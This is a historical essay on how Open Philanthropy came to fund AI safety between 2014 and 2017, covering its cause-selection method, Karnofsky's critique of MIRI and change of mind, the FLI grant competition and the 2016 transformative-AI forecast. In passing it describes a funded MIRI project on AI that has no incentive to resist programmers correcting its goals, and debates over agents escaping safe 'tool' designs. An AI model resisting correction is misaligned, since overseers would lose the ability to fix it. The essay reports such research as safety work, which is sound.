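# Open Philanthropy from GiveWell Labs to its first AI grants, 2014–2017

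## From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy: how causes were chosen, 2011–2015

Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. It began as a research project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an early and large funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Three years earlier, it had provisionally ranked AI third on its list of global catastrophic risks, meaning risks bad enough to worsen humanity's long-term course, up to the end of civilisation or extinction.

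### GiveWell Labs, Good Ventures and a new name

GiveWell was known for recommending a few evidence-backed charities that serve the global poor. By 2011, two of its practices had begun to narrow its search too much. Its staff disqualified charities outside the areas they had picked in advance, and because they could not promise a charity any particular sum, they had to look for organisations that could use almost any amount. In September 2011, GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a research arm that was free of both constraints and could consider any form of giving in any sector. GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on Labs. Donors had promised Labs at least $1 million before it had recommended anything.

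GiveWell already had ties to a much larger donor. Tuna and Moskovitz, who meant to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. In December, *Guest post from Cari Tuna* announced $750,000 for GiveWell's two top charities. By the following June, the two organizations planned to "act as a single team" with a common list of priorities, while each kept full authority over its own money. In *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, Karnofsky (2012) thought that nonprofits with a shared mission could manage such an arrangement in a way that companies, with profits to divide, could not. The two organizations did not plan to merge, but in a paper for the August 2012 board meeting, GiveWell's leaders warned that a closer relationship might make it harder for GiveWell to keep control of its research agenda and to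 convince its other donors that it had done so.

On 20 August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, explained that the partners wanted a name that did not belong to one of them, and some distance between the GiveWell brand and work that was turning into "something extremely different" from picking proven charities. "Open" meant both open to many possible causes and open about the reasoning. At first the project was only a brand, with a logo and a website, and its staff still worked for GiveWell or Good Ventures. Good Ventures, in *Introducing the Open Philanthropy Project* (2014), called the change a better way to communicate and said it involved no change of process. Karnofsky added, in reply to a reader's comment on the GiveWell blog announcement (GiveWell, 2014), that people should not assume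 the project's positions had the same support behind them as GiveWell's, and that where that support was missing, the staff had chosen not to aim for it.

Legal separation took almost three more years. On 1 June 2017 a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC, began operating independently. It had bought the project's assets from GiveWell for $2.65 million and taken on 15 GiveWell employees, including Karnofsky. According to GiveWell, the three board members with a role on both sides (Tuna, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld) took no part in the decision. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that the two groups would not have chosen to merge if they had first met that year, and that he did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable work to undermine GiveWell's reputation. He and his colleagues chose a company over a private foundation so that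 the staff could also recommend investments and gifts to groups without charitable status. The company employed the staff and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund usually provided the money.

### Choosing causes before grants

GiveWell's method for choosing causes grew out of a criticism of other foundations. In *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), its staff observed that most large foundations choose their problem areas "from the heart" and only afterwards bring in experts and strategy. They guessed that this first choice accounts for most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do, even though donors ask the fewest critical questions about it. So they set out to compare causes, meaning whole problem areas such as biosecurity or criminal justice reform, before considering particular grants.

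By May 2014 the team had settled on three criteria, which Karnofsky (2014) defined for political causes in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. Importance is the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory, and tractability is the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness, which Open Philanthropy later reversed and renamed neglectedness, is how much effort already goes towards the same goal. Karnofsky admitted that his team could judge all three only at "low resolution". For importance, they were confident only of telling enormous issues from reasonable ones and reasonable ones from minor ones, and not in every case. The criteria also overlap. Judging the value of a victory requires some idea of which victories are possible, and a newcomer has more hope of changing a less crowded field.

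He therefore looked for causes that stood out clearly on one criterion, rather than combining the three into a score. Among causes that stood out on the same criterion, he looked for those that held up well on the other two. He reasoned that any one of the three might turn out to be the one that an outsider can detect reliably. Experience has since changed how the organisation weighs the criteria. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that staff now put significantly more weight on importance than they did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, which they found hard to predict. That shift favours causes like AI risk, where the stakes may be vast and it is unclear how to make progress.

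The staff investigated causes at increasing depth. For a shallow investigation, someone spoke to a few experts, read background material and asked how important the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who was already working on it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* (2018), a medium-depth investigation adds many more conversations, a review of the academic literature and sometimes a few small grants. It ends with a tentative judgement about whether the field has enough good grant opportunities to justify looking for a full-time programme officer. When GiveWell reported on its progress in 2013, it had published ten shallow reports and one of medium depth.

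In *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, Karnofsky (2013) proposed learning about causes by spending money on them. He would hire potential programme officers as consultants on trial, pay groups of specialists to draft a strategy, and make exploratory grants of about $100,000 with much less vetting than GiveWell's usual recommendations. Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, a fraction of one percent of what Good Ventures expected to give in its lifetime. Karnofsky was willing to waste some of this money because he had more money than staff time.

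The weak point of this procedure was how causes came up for investigation. Karnofsky's team looked into causes that they already suspected other philanthropists were neglecting, or that someone in their network had suggested. Most of the people they could find who compared catastrophic risks with one another had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members had taken a strong interest in these risks for years.

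### The June 2014 ranking

In June 2014, Alexander Berger, then a GiveWell researcher and later Open Philanthropy's chief executive, applied the criteria to catastrophic risks in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014). He found that these risks, as a class, were important and uncrowded. Insurers and governments pay little attention to very unlikely events, and many of the people who would gain from prevention belong to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account. The risks looked poor on tractability because humanity has little practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time, and because a funder would struggle to know whether its money had reduced a risk. Berger tentatively judged that importance and uncrowdedness outweighed poor tractability.

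Within the class he ranked human-made dangers above natural ones, partly because of a short calculation. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every period of 10,000 years, its chance of surviving thirty periods in a row, roughly the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since humans are still here, the natural risk has probably been lower than 10% per period.

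This sets only a loose ceiling. With a 1% risk per period, the chance of surviving all thirty periods comes to about 74%, so the age of the species hardly distinguishes a 1% risk from none. But a loose ceiling is enough for Berger's purpose. Even the 10% rate works out at only about 0.1% per century, while he thought that his leading candidates might each carry a chance of 1% or more of extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years. (Extreme harm includes outcomes short of extinction, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

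Berger noted in passing that anthropic bias could make the argument suspect. Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species, so observers on a dangerous planet would see the same unbroken record of survival as those on a safe one. The record may therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous the past was. Berger's other evidence is less affected by this problem. Astronomers, for example, can count asteroids directly instead of inferring the risk from human survival. The US National Research Council had put the odds of an asteroid impact large enough for a possible global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 per year, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size and found none on course for Earth in the next few centuries, which left a risk of something like 1 in 100,000 per century. For volcanic eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures, he had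 only an upper bound of about 1% per century, and estimates of their frequency differed by several orders of magnitude.

Biosecurity, which covered pandemics, bioterrorism and research that others could turn into weapons, came first. It involved a credible present danger, especially from influenza, and a more speculative one from new biotechnology. The US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field. Second came geoengineering, meaning research on cooling the planet artificially and on who should be allowed to do it. Berger found only about $10 million a year in funding for it worldwide. Some critics feared that such research would weaken the will to cut emissions, which he thought relatively unlikely. American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear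 security, and he considered both fields more crowded.

AI came third, and Berger warned that his colleagues disagreed about it. As far as he could tell, most academic AI researchers saw no substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents, though many took accidents and AI-enabled crime seriously. He was inclined to defer to them but hesitated because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought funding one could be worthwhile even if it proved the majority right. If Open Philanthropy took up AI, he expected it to spend less there than on the other two causes.

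Karnofsky included a dissenting note in the same post. He agreed that expert opinion weighed against doing much now, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify work even if it was fairly unlikely to have an effect. He was unsure whether so few people were working on the problem because experts had "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or whether experts were failing to act even though action might well help. He guessed the second, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

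### Karnofsky's case against MIRI

Karnofsky had once given the opposite answer. In 2007 he met supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. MIRI was an early organisation working on what he later called the value alignment problem, or how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people actually want. He did not think MIRI was a good place for a donor's money, but he never thought the subject absurd. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed.

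Karnofsky set out the full case in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. MIRI hoped to develop a theory that would guarantee that a superhuman AI had "Friendly" goals before anyone switched it on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if MIRI's staff believed they had such a proof and a hundred brilliant people had checked it. He cited a commenter's point that cryptographers keep proving systems secure and then discovering that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. He also thought it more than 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant to the AI that people eventually build.

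Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned the difference between "tools" and "agents". Both kinds of software first work out which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, shows the best one, and has no aim of its own that would give it a reason to trick the driver. He argued that practically all software worked as a tool, that superhuman AI could too, and that MIRI, by assuming an agent, was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

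Jaan Tallinn, a MIRI supporter, had already challenged this idea in an email exchange published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He argued that a safe tool is unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and then takes that step. Karnofsky agreed that such a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but he thought the danger came from the user and that research on Friendliness would do little to reduce it.

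He gave at least as much weight to MIRI's standing. It had no impressive endorsements from people with relevant expertise, it avoided tests of its abilities, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and broadly agreed that either the complaints were correct or MIRI had never clearly answered them in writing. He defended the organisation at length in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

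### What changed his mind

Four years later, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky (2016) described the assumption behind the critique. He had believed that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is to have a community of recognised experts. Since those experts had not endorsed MIRI, he had inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at what those counterarguments were.

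Karnofsky began to doubt this assumption after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but had no definite reasons to dismiss the risk. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that the value alignment problem was real. None of the critics Karnofsky read made an argument like his own about tools. A conference on AI safety in January 2015, which two people attended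 on GiveWell's behalf, completed his change of mind.

Technical developments also influenced Karnofsky's thinking. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he came to think this might make an agent easier and quicker to build than a tool. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, makes it extremely hard to see why a system produces a given answer, whereas the tool he had in mind was supposed to show its reasoning. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that superhuman chess programs came far more from people writing the right algorithm than from programs teaching themselves from the rules. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules.

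By early 2015 he had a new explanation for the silence. He now thought that no academic field clearly covered the risks from advanced AI, so the people he had taken for experts had mostly never examined the question. Open Philanthropy gives heavy weight to its leaders' judgment, and in a summary it published in 2016, he called his own change from sceptic to advocate a major factor in its decision to take up the cause.

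The best evidence for Karnofsky's inference is the failed prediction about *Superintelligence*. If researchers had a decisive objection to MIRI's case, a prominent book making that case gave them an occasion to raise it, and Karnofsky looked for one without finding it. The other evidence is weaker. He knew ordinary researchers' opinions largely through friends, a small and probably friendly sample, and he conceded that the open letter issued after the conference was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. The explanation was also not really new to him. In May 2011, a year before Karnofsky published his critique, Tallinn had told him that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" and had quoted a Google researcher who urged his colleagues to listen to MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

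Some researchers had engaged, and they had objections. In October 2013 Karnofsky brought two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic), to a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Steinhardt doubted that engineers must build safety in from the ground up, and Amodei doubted that containing a vision system nobody fully understands makes an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that when a system can rewrite itself, each change could be a critical failure, and that tests on a weaker system may not carry over to a much stronger one. Steinhardt's and Amodei's objections were to MIRI's research plan. Neither man gave a reason to think advanced AI would be safe, and Steinhardt agreed that making a superintelligence safe would take far more work than making a Mars rover safe. Karnofsky's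 inference is therefore better supported for the cause than for MIRI's approach to it.

If researchers were silent because they had not thought about the risk, their silence is not evidence for or against it. Once Karnofsky had concluded that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, disagreement from AI researchers could no longer count for much, which made his new view harder to refute than his old one. The public assessment that Berger had wanted to pay for would have been a more direct test than friends' reports and the reception of a book.

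### The March 2015 list

The official ranking changed more slowly than Karnofsky's own views. In October 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky 2014) still named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders, while AI was being investigated in less depth. The staff then paused the AI work to wait for the January conference.

GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* of March 2015 listed new priorities. Biosecurity remained first, and the most urgent task was to hire someone to work on it full time. The field suited a specialist because it was large and complicated, involving governments, companies and international bodies. AI shared the second tier with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms, and work that cut across several risks. Geomagnetic storms had stayed on the list despite Berger's general argument about natural hazards, because experts disagreed widely about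 how much damage a severe storm could do to power grids.

This placing reflected doubts about crowdedness, or how much funding the work already had from others. The staff still called AI "highly important and worthy of investment" and named it as the one risk on the list that might threaten civilisation more than biosecurity risks did. The field was small, but just after the conference Elon Musk had committed $10 million to AI safety research through the conference's organiser, the Future of Life Institute. AI had been attractive in 2014 because almost nobody was funding the work, and that might no longer have been true within weeks of Karnofsky's being convinced. GiveWell's staff decided to keep in close touch with the institute, see what Musk's money paid for, and look for the gaps it left.

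## The 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute's AI safety competition

Musk's $10 million paid for the first open competition for AI safety grants. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how crowded the field had become. The competition gave them a way to find out, because if good proposals went unfunded, there was still room for another donor. The staff followed the process from the inside, decided that there was room, and added $1,186,000.

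### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a young organisation in Boston, run almost entirely by volunteers and led by the physicist Max Tegmark. In early January 2015 it brought 79 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, who had debated tools and agents with Karnofsky in 2011, was one of FLI's founders and paid for the conference. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) ranged from labour economics and liability law to a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about whether machines might rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. Musk and Bostrom spoke in that session, and Yudkowsky was on its panel with Shane Legg, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. FLI kept journalists out so that people could speak freely.

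An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) put the total at over 8,600 by the end of the year. Signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

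The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions "potential pitfalls" but neither extinction nor superintelligence, so its signatories did not have to agree to much. The institute was blunter in its call for proposals later that month, writing that creating human-level AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Open Philanthropy's staff drew a fairly modest conclusion from the letter, which its text supports: many people with relevant expertise thought that the technology might carry real risks and that useful research on them could begin.

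Musk announced his $10 million gift within two weeks of the conference and said he was responding to the researchers who had signed. The gift was very large for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) lists budgets of about $1 million a year each for MIRI and Bostrom's research group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Musk's gift would have funded both for about five years.

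### The competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round and held back the other $4 million for whichever areas turned out best. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described two kinds of award. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million would fund new AI policy research centres. Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI also wanted work that conventional funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, would probably not fund.

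Short proposals were due on 1 March, about six weeks after Musk's announcement. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $105 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to send full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May.

Open Philanthropy was already involved by then, as Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, had attended the conference with Jacob Steinhardt. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why staff cared about the process as well as the winners. The competition was the first attempt to fund mainstream academics specifically for AI safety, and good researchers who were rejected or went through a badly run process might not come back to the subject.

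Lempel read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who was working at OpenAI by 2017. Amodei also joined FLI's review panel. Near the end of the first round, Open Philanthropy told FLI it might make a grant, and FLI let Open Philanthropy's staff comment on which proposals should advance. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, because $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. It did this partly to help FLI plan the second round, and so committed most of the eventual sum before reviewers had finished evaluating the full proposals.

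In late June staff attended the panel meeting that settled the awards, and concentrated on the proposals whose fate depended on the extra money. They chose $1,186,000 because it would let FLI fund everything the panel had placed in its strongest group. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July, about one in eight of those who had applied. It reported awards of $7.1 million in all, of which Open Philanthropy's share was about a sixth. (The individual grants in FLI's annual report add up to only $6.7 million, which would make the share nearer 18%.)

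### Musk's yearly limit

The additional grant was more useful than its size suggests because a condition on Musk's $6 million required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could propose projects of one, two or three years and generally wanted the same amount each year.

Suppose that every project costs $100,000 a year. Twenty three-year projects would use $2 million a year, or the whole $6 million over three years. If five of the best twenty proposals are for only one year, the first year still costs $2 million, but the remaining fifteen projects cost $1.5 million in each of the next two years, leaving $1 million unspent in total. FLI cannot use that money to start more projects in the first year, because it has already spent that year's allowance. The panel therefore has a reason to prefer a weaker three-year project to a better one-year project.

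A second donor who doesn't impose the condition can pay $500,000 for the five short projects. Musk's first-year money can then cover five more three-year projects, and FLI can spend all of it. In this example, the extra $500,000 raises the total from $5 million to $6.5 million.

Lempel also helped applicants spread short projects over a longer period without extra funding. For instance, a one-year budget of $120,000 would become $40,000 a year for three years. Many of those he approached agreed. Open Philanthropy's staff later thought that about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without his work on their budgets.

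### What the 37 teams set out to do

The awards covered computer science, law, economics and policy. These are some of them, with the amounts from FLI's annual report:

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Value alignment and moral reasoning in machines | $342,727 |
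| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Learning human values from behaviour | $227,212 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Detecting unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously in them | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff | Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Fuxin Li | Georgia Tech | Predicting when a deep network will be wrong | $121,642 |
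| Michael Webb | Stanford | Managing the transition to an AI economy | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | AI guided by what a human overseer would have done | $50,000 |

The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show how differently the teams approached the value alignment problem. Evans started from algorithms that infer what people want from what they choose, on the assumption that people always choose well. Under that assumption, someone who keeps putting off a tax return would appear to want to file it late. His team planned to allow for procrastination, impulse and poor planning. Fallenstein's team at MIRI planned to develop simplified models of an AI that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Open Philanthropy's staff liked this breadth because they did not think anyone could yet tell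 which lines of research would matter once AI became powerful.

MIRI submitted two proposals and won grants for both, worth $299,310 in total, three years after Karnofsky had advised donors against funding it. Open Philanthropy's close ties to people in the field complicate that result. GiveWell disclosed that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. Outside experts also reviewed the proposals, which limits how much these ties could have mattered.

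### The follow-up review

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the projects about eighteen months after they began. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Based on first-year reports, the staff judged that six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

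The result is decent, but the evidence for it is not strong. The grantees wrote the reports, and Dewey, who made many of the judgements in the review, had helped to run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. The staff also became less certain of what the grant had changed. In 2015 they thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the extra projects without it. By 2017 they found it plausible that the panel would have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets.

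Amodei had argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Lempel and Dewey believed that those ten would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. About half of all finalists won, so the proposals Amodei had rescued did almost as well as the rest. This suggests that the first-round reviewers had been missing good work, though Amodei was hardly a neutral member of the panel, and his four winners may have taken money from other proposals that were nearly as good.

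Dewey also gave a rough opinion of the whole set. He thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and he and Lempel found another nine promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. They were less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy. Eight other grants had gone to people or groups within effective altruism who they thought were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Dewey had little confidence in these ratings because he had not studied the projects in depth.

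Lempel concluded that taking part was worth the money, but he was less confident that it was worth the substantial time he had put in.

### Small budgets and relabelled research

The reviewers were surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. The average budget was around $60,000 a year, less than they expected one graduate student to cost. The likely explanation is an email from FLI to applicants, which GiveWell reproduced in a footnote to its 2015 account. FLI predicted a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a still higher rate for $100,000 projects. It told applicants, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". The median award was $125,000, and no project grant came close to the $500,000 that the call had allowed.

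Making smaller grants let FLI fund more teams, but it made applying less worthwhile for researchers with other options. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. GiveWell's staff suspected that this was partly because the grants were small, and that it might help explain why the winners included so little deep learning, though they never got to ask the people who had left. Li's was the only winning project with a deep network in its title. The shortage of deep learning work was a serious gap because the difficulty of seeing inside such networks was one of the things that had changed Karnofsky's mind about AI risk.

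By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff had also grown more worried about researchers who call their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. FLI's call made this easy because it accepted almost any project that would make AI more robust. Its examples included software verification and computer security, which were established fields long before the competition. Small grants probably made the problem worse, because a team can easily add $60,000 a year to an existing project but would find it hard to start a new one with that amount.

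Relations with FLI were sometimes awkward, because FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while also helping it to judge whether the money was needed. Before the second round, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They called such problems minor, and they blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the press release. But the case for the grant depended on there being more good proposals than money, so it mattered that Lempel and Amodei had read the applications themselves. Open Philanthropy still made five more grants to FLI by 2020, of between $100,000 and $250,000 each.

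### What the money added

FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures measure activity rather than usefulness, and GiveWell's staff had named useless research as the main risk of the grant. The competition may also have had wider influence. Russell persuaded the National Science Foundation to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals, but the official who approached him had done so partly because of the open letter, so the letter may deserve more credit than the grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also wondered whether the competition had encouraged a US defence research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of a link.

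Most of this would have happened without Open Philanthropy, since Musk's $6 million was already there. Open Philanthropy's money accounts for about eight projects at most. If those projects were as productive as the others, they produced about nine of the 43 papers. Amodei's advocacy accounts for up to four more, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The staff thought their funding had probably made only a small difference to the competition's broader effects. They also contributed advice, budgeting and Amodei's judgement. They had considered a grant partly because they hoped FLI would give a potential donor more of a say.

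The competition also partly answered the question about crowdedness. Even after Musk's gift, some good proposals lacked funding, but not very many. Applicants had asked for $105 million, and an extra $1.2 million covered everything in the panel's strongest group. The pressure on budgets and the withdrawals make the shortage of good proposals look worse than it was. Still, another large grant to the same competition would have had to fund weaker projects, and a funder who wanted to spend much more would first have had to help more good researchers enter the field. According to Open Philanthropy's account of its work that year, working on the grant led its staff to think that AI risk might justify a full-time hire, and they took on Dewey for a trial.

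## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a major priority

Open Philanthropy used Dewey's trial to map the researchers, funders and institutions working on AI risk, and then kept him on. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that over the same period he also changed his view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive. In 2016 he made AI risk a major priority for the organisation and explained why in two long posts that May.

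### More staff time than any other cause

The commitment was mainly of staff time. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Dewey to AI risk full time and promised significant time from himself and Beckstead. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of three other causes (biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare) but set no figure for AI.

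This was an odd choice for an organisation with more money than staff time. Karnofsky usually preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which his staff could investigate quickly, and he saw few of them in AI. Even so, he wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that he planned to spend more senior staff time on AI that year than on any other cause. This would leave him and Beckstead less time to choose causes and estimate how much good different grants did. Karnofsky was willing to accept this for about a year and then review it. He defended the decision as an example of hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants may fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously.

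### What counts as transformative AI

The case rested on a new term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of these ways:

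- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, without human help and at about the cost of human workers.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

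Neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He based his forecast on the detailed definition. Its condition about jobs depends only on what AI systems can do, so AI could meet it before employers had replaced any workers.

Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" over Bostrom's "superintelligence" because he wanted to include AI with narrower abilities. A superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain, but an AI that could only read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system could carry different risks from a superintelligence, and it might be developed without copying most of what human brains do. Karnofsky took the number of possible routes into account in his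 forecast.

The wider term describes a more likely event, but one less closely connected to disaster. Karnofsky thought the idea of a globally catastrophic accident made sense only for certain kinds of transformative AI. A 10% chance of transformative AI therefore implies a smaller chance of the machines that most worried Bostrom.

### The forecast

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By this he meant that he was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%. Without this view, he would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but given it a lower priority.

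Karnofsky got little help from surveys of experts. The most useful one, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, asked leading researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years Karnofsky was considering. However, he suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought. People who agree to answer such questions may be unusually excited about AI, which would make their dates too early. They may also have overlooked how fast the field was growing, which would make their dates too late.

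Trends offered no better basis for a forecast. The closest to a relevant one was the falling cost of a computer with the processing power of a human brain. Researchers might already have built such a computer by 2016, depending on which estimate of the brain's processing power one used, but processing power alone is a poor guide to what software can do with it.

Karnofsky gave most weight to long private discussions with three friends who were researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They wanted to know whether progress would need very many specialised insights or only a few general ones. Deep learning had made the second possibility look more realistic. In a standard test of image recognition, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Similar methods were spreading to speech, translation and the board game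 Go. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

The three advisers and three other early-career researchers then listed "core open problems", the kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. It was not clear that the list was long or that any of the problems required decades of trial and error, and many looked as if they might share a solution. Taken together, the six researchers' opinions suggested a probability of 10% or more. For comparison, Karnofsky gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% or lower chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because in that case he could name several slow steps that stood in the way.

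Outsiders could not check most of this, since the list was private, and Karnofsky did not expect his post to convince them. He did say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or lower odds from his advisers, which makes his forecast better than a guess. His claim that a figure below 10% would have "no solid justification" is less persuasive, because he had just conceded that nobody had a solid basis for any estimate, which would include 10%.

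He also had to answer an argument from his own 2012 critique of MIRI, in which he had rejected "Pascal's Mugging", the reasoning that even a tiny, unsupported chance of an enormous payoff should decide where money goes. He replied that his 10% estimate came from investigating the question and was within the range where he felt able to tell one probability from another.

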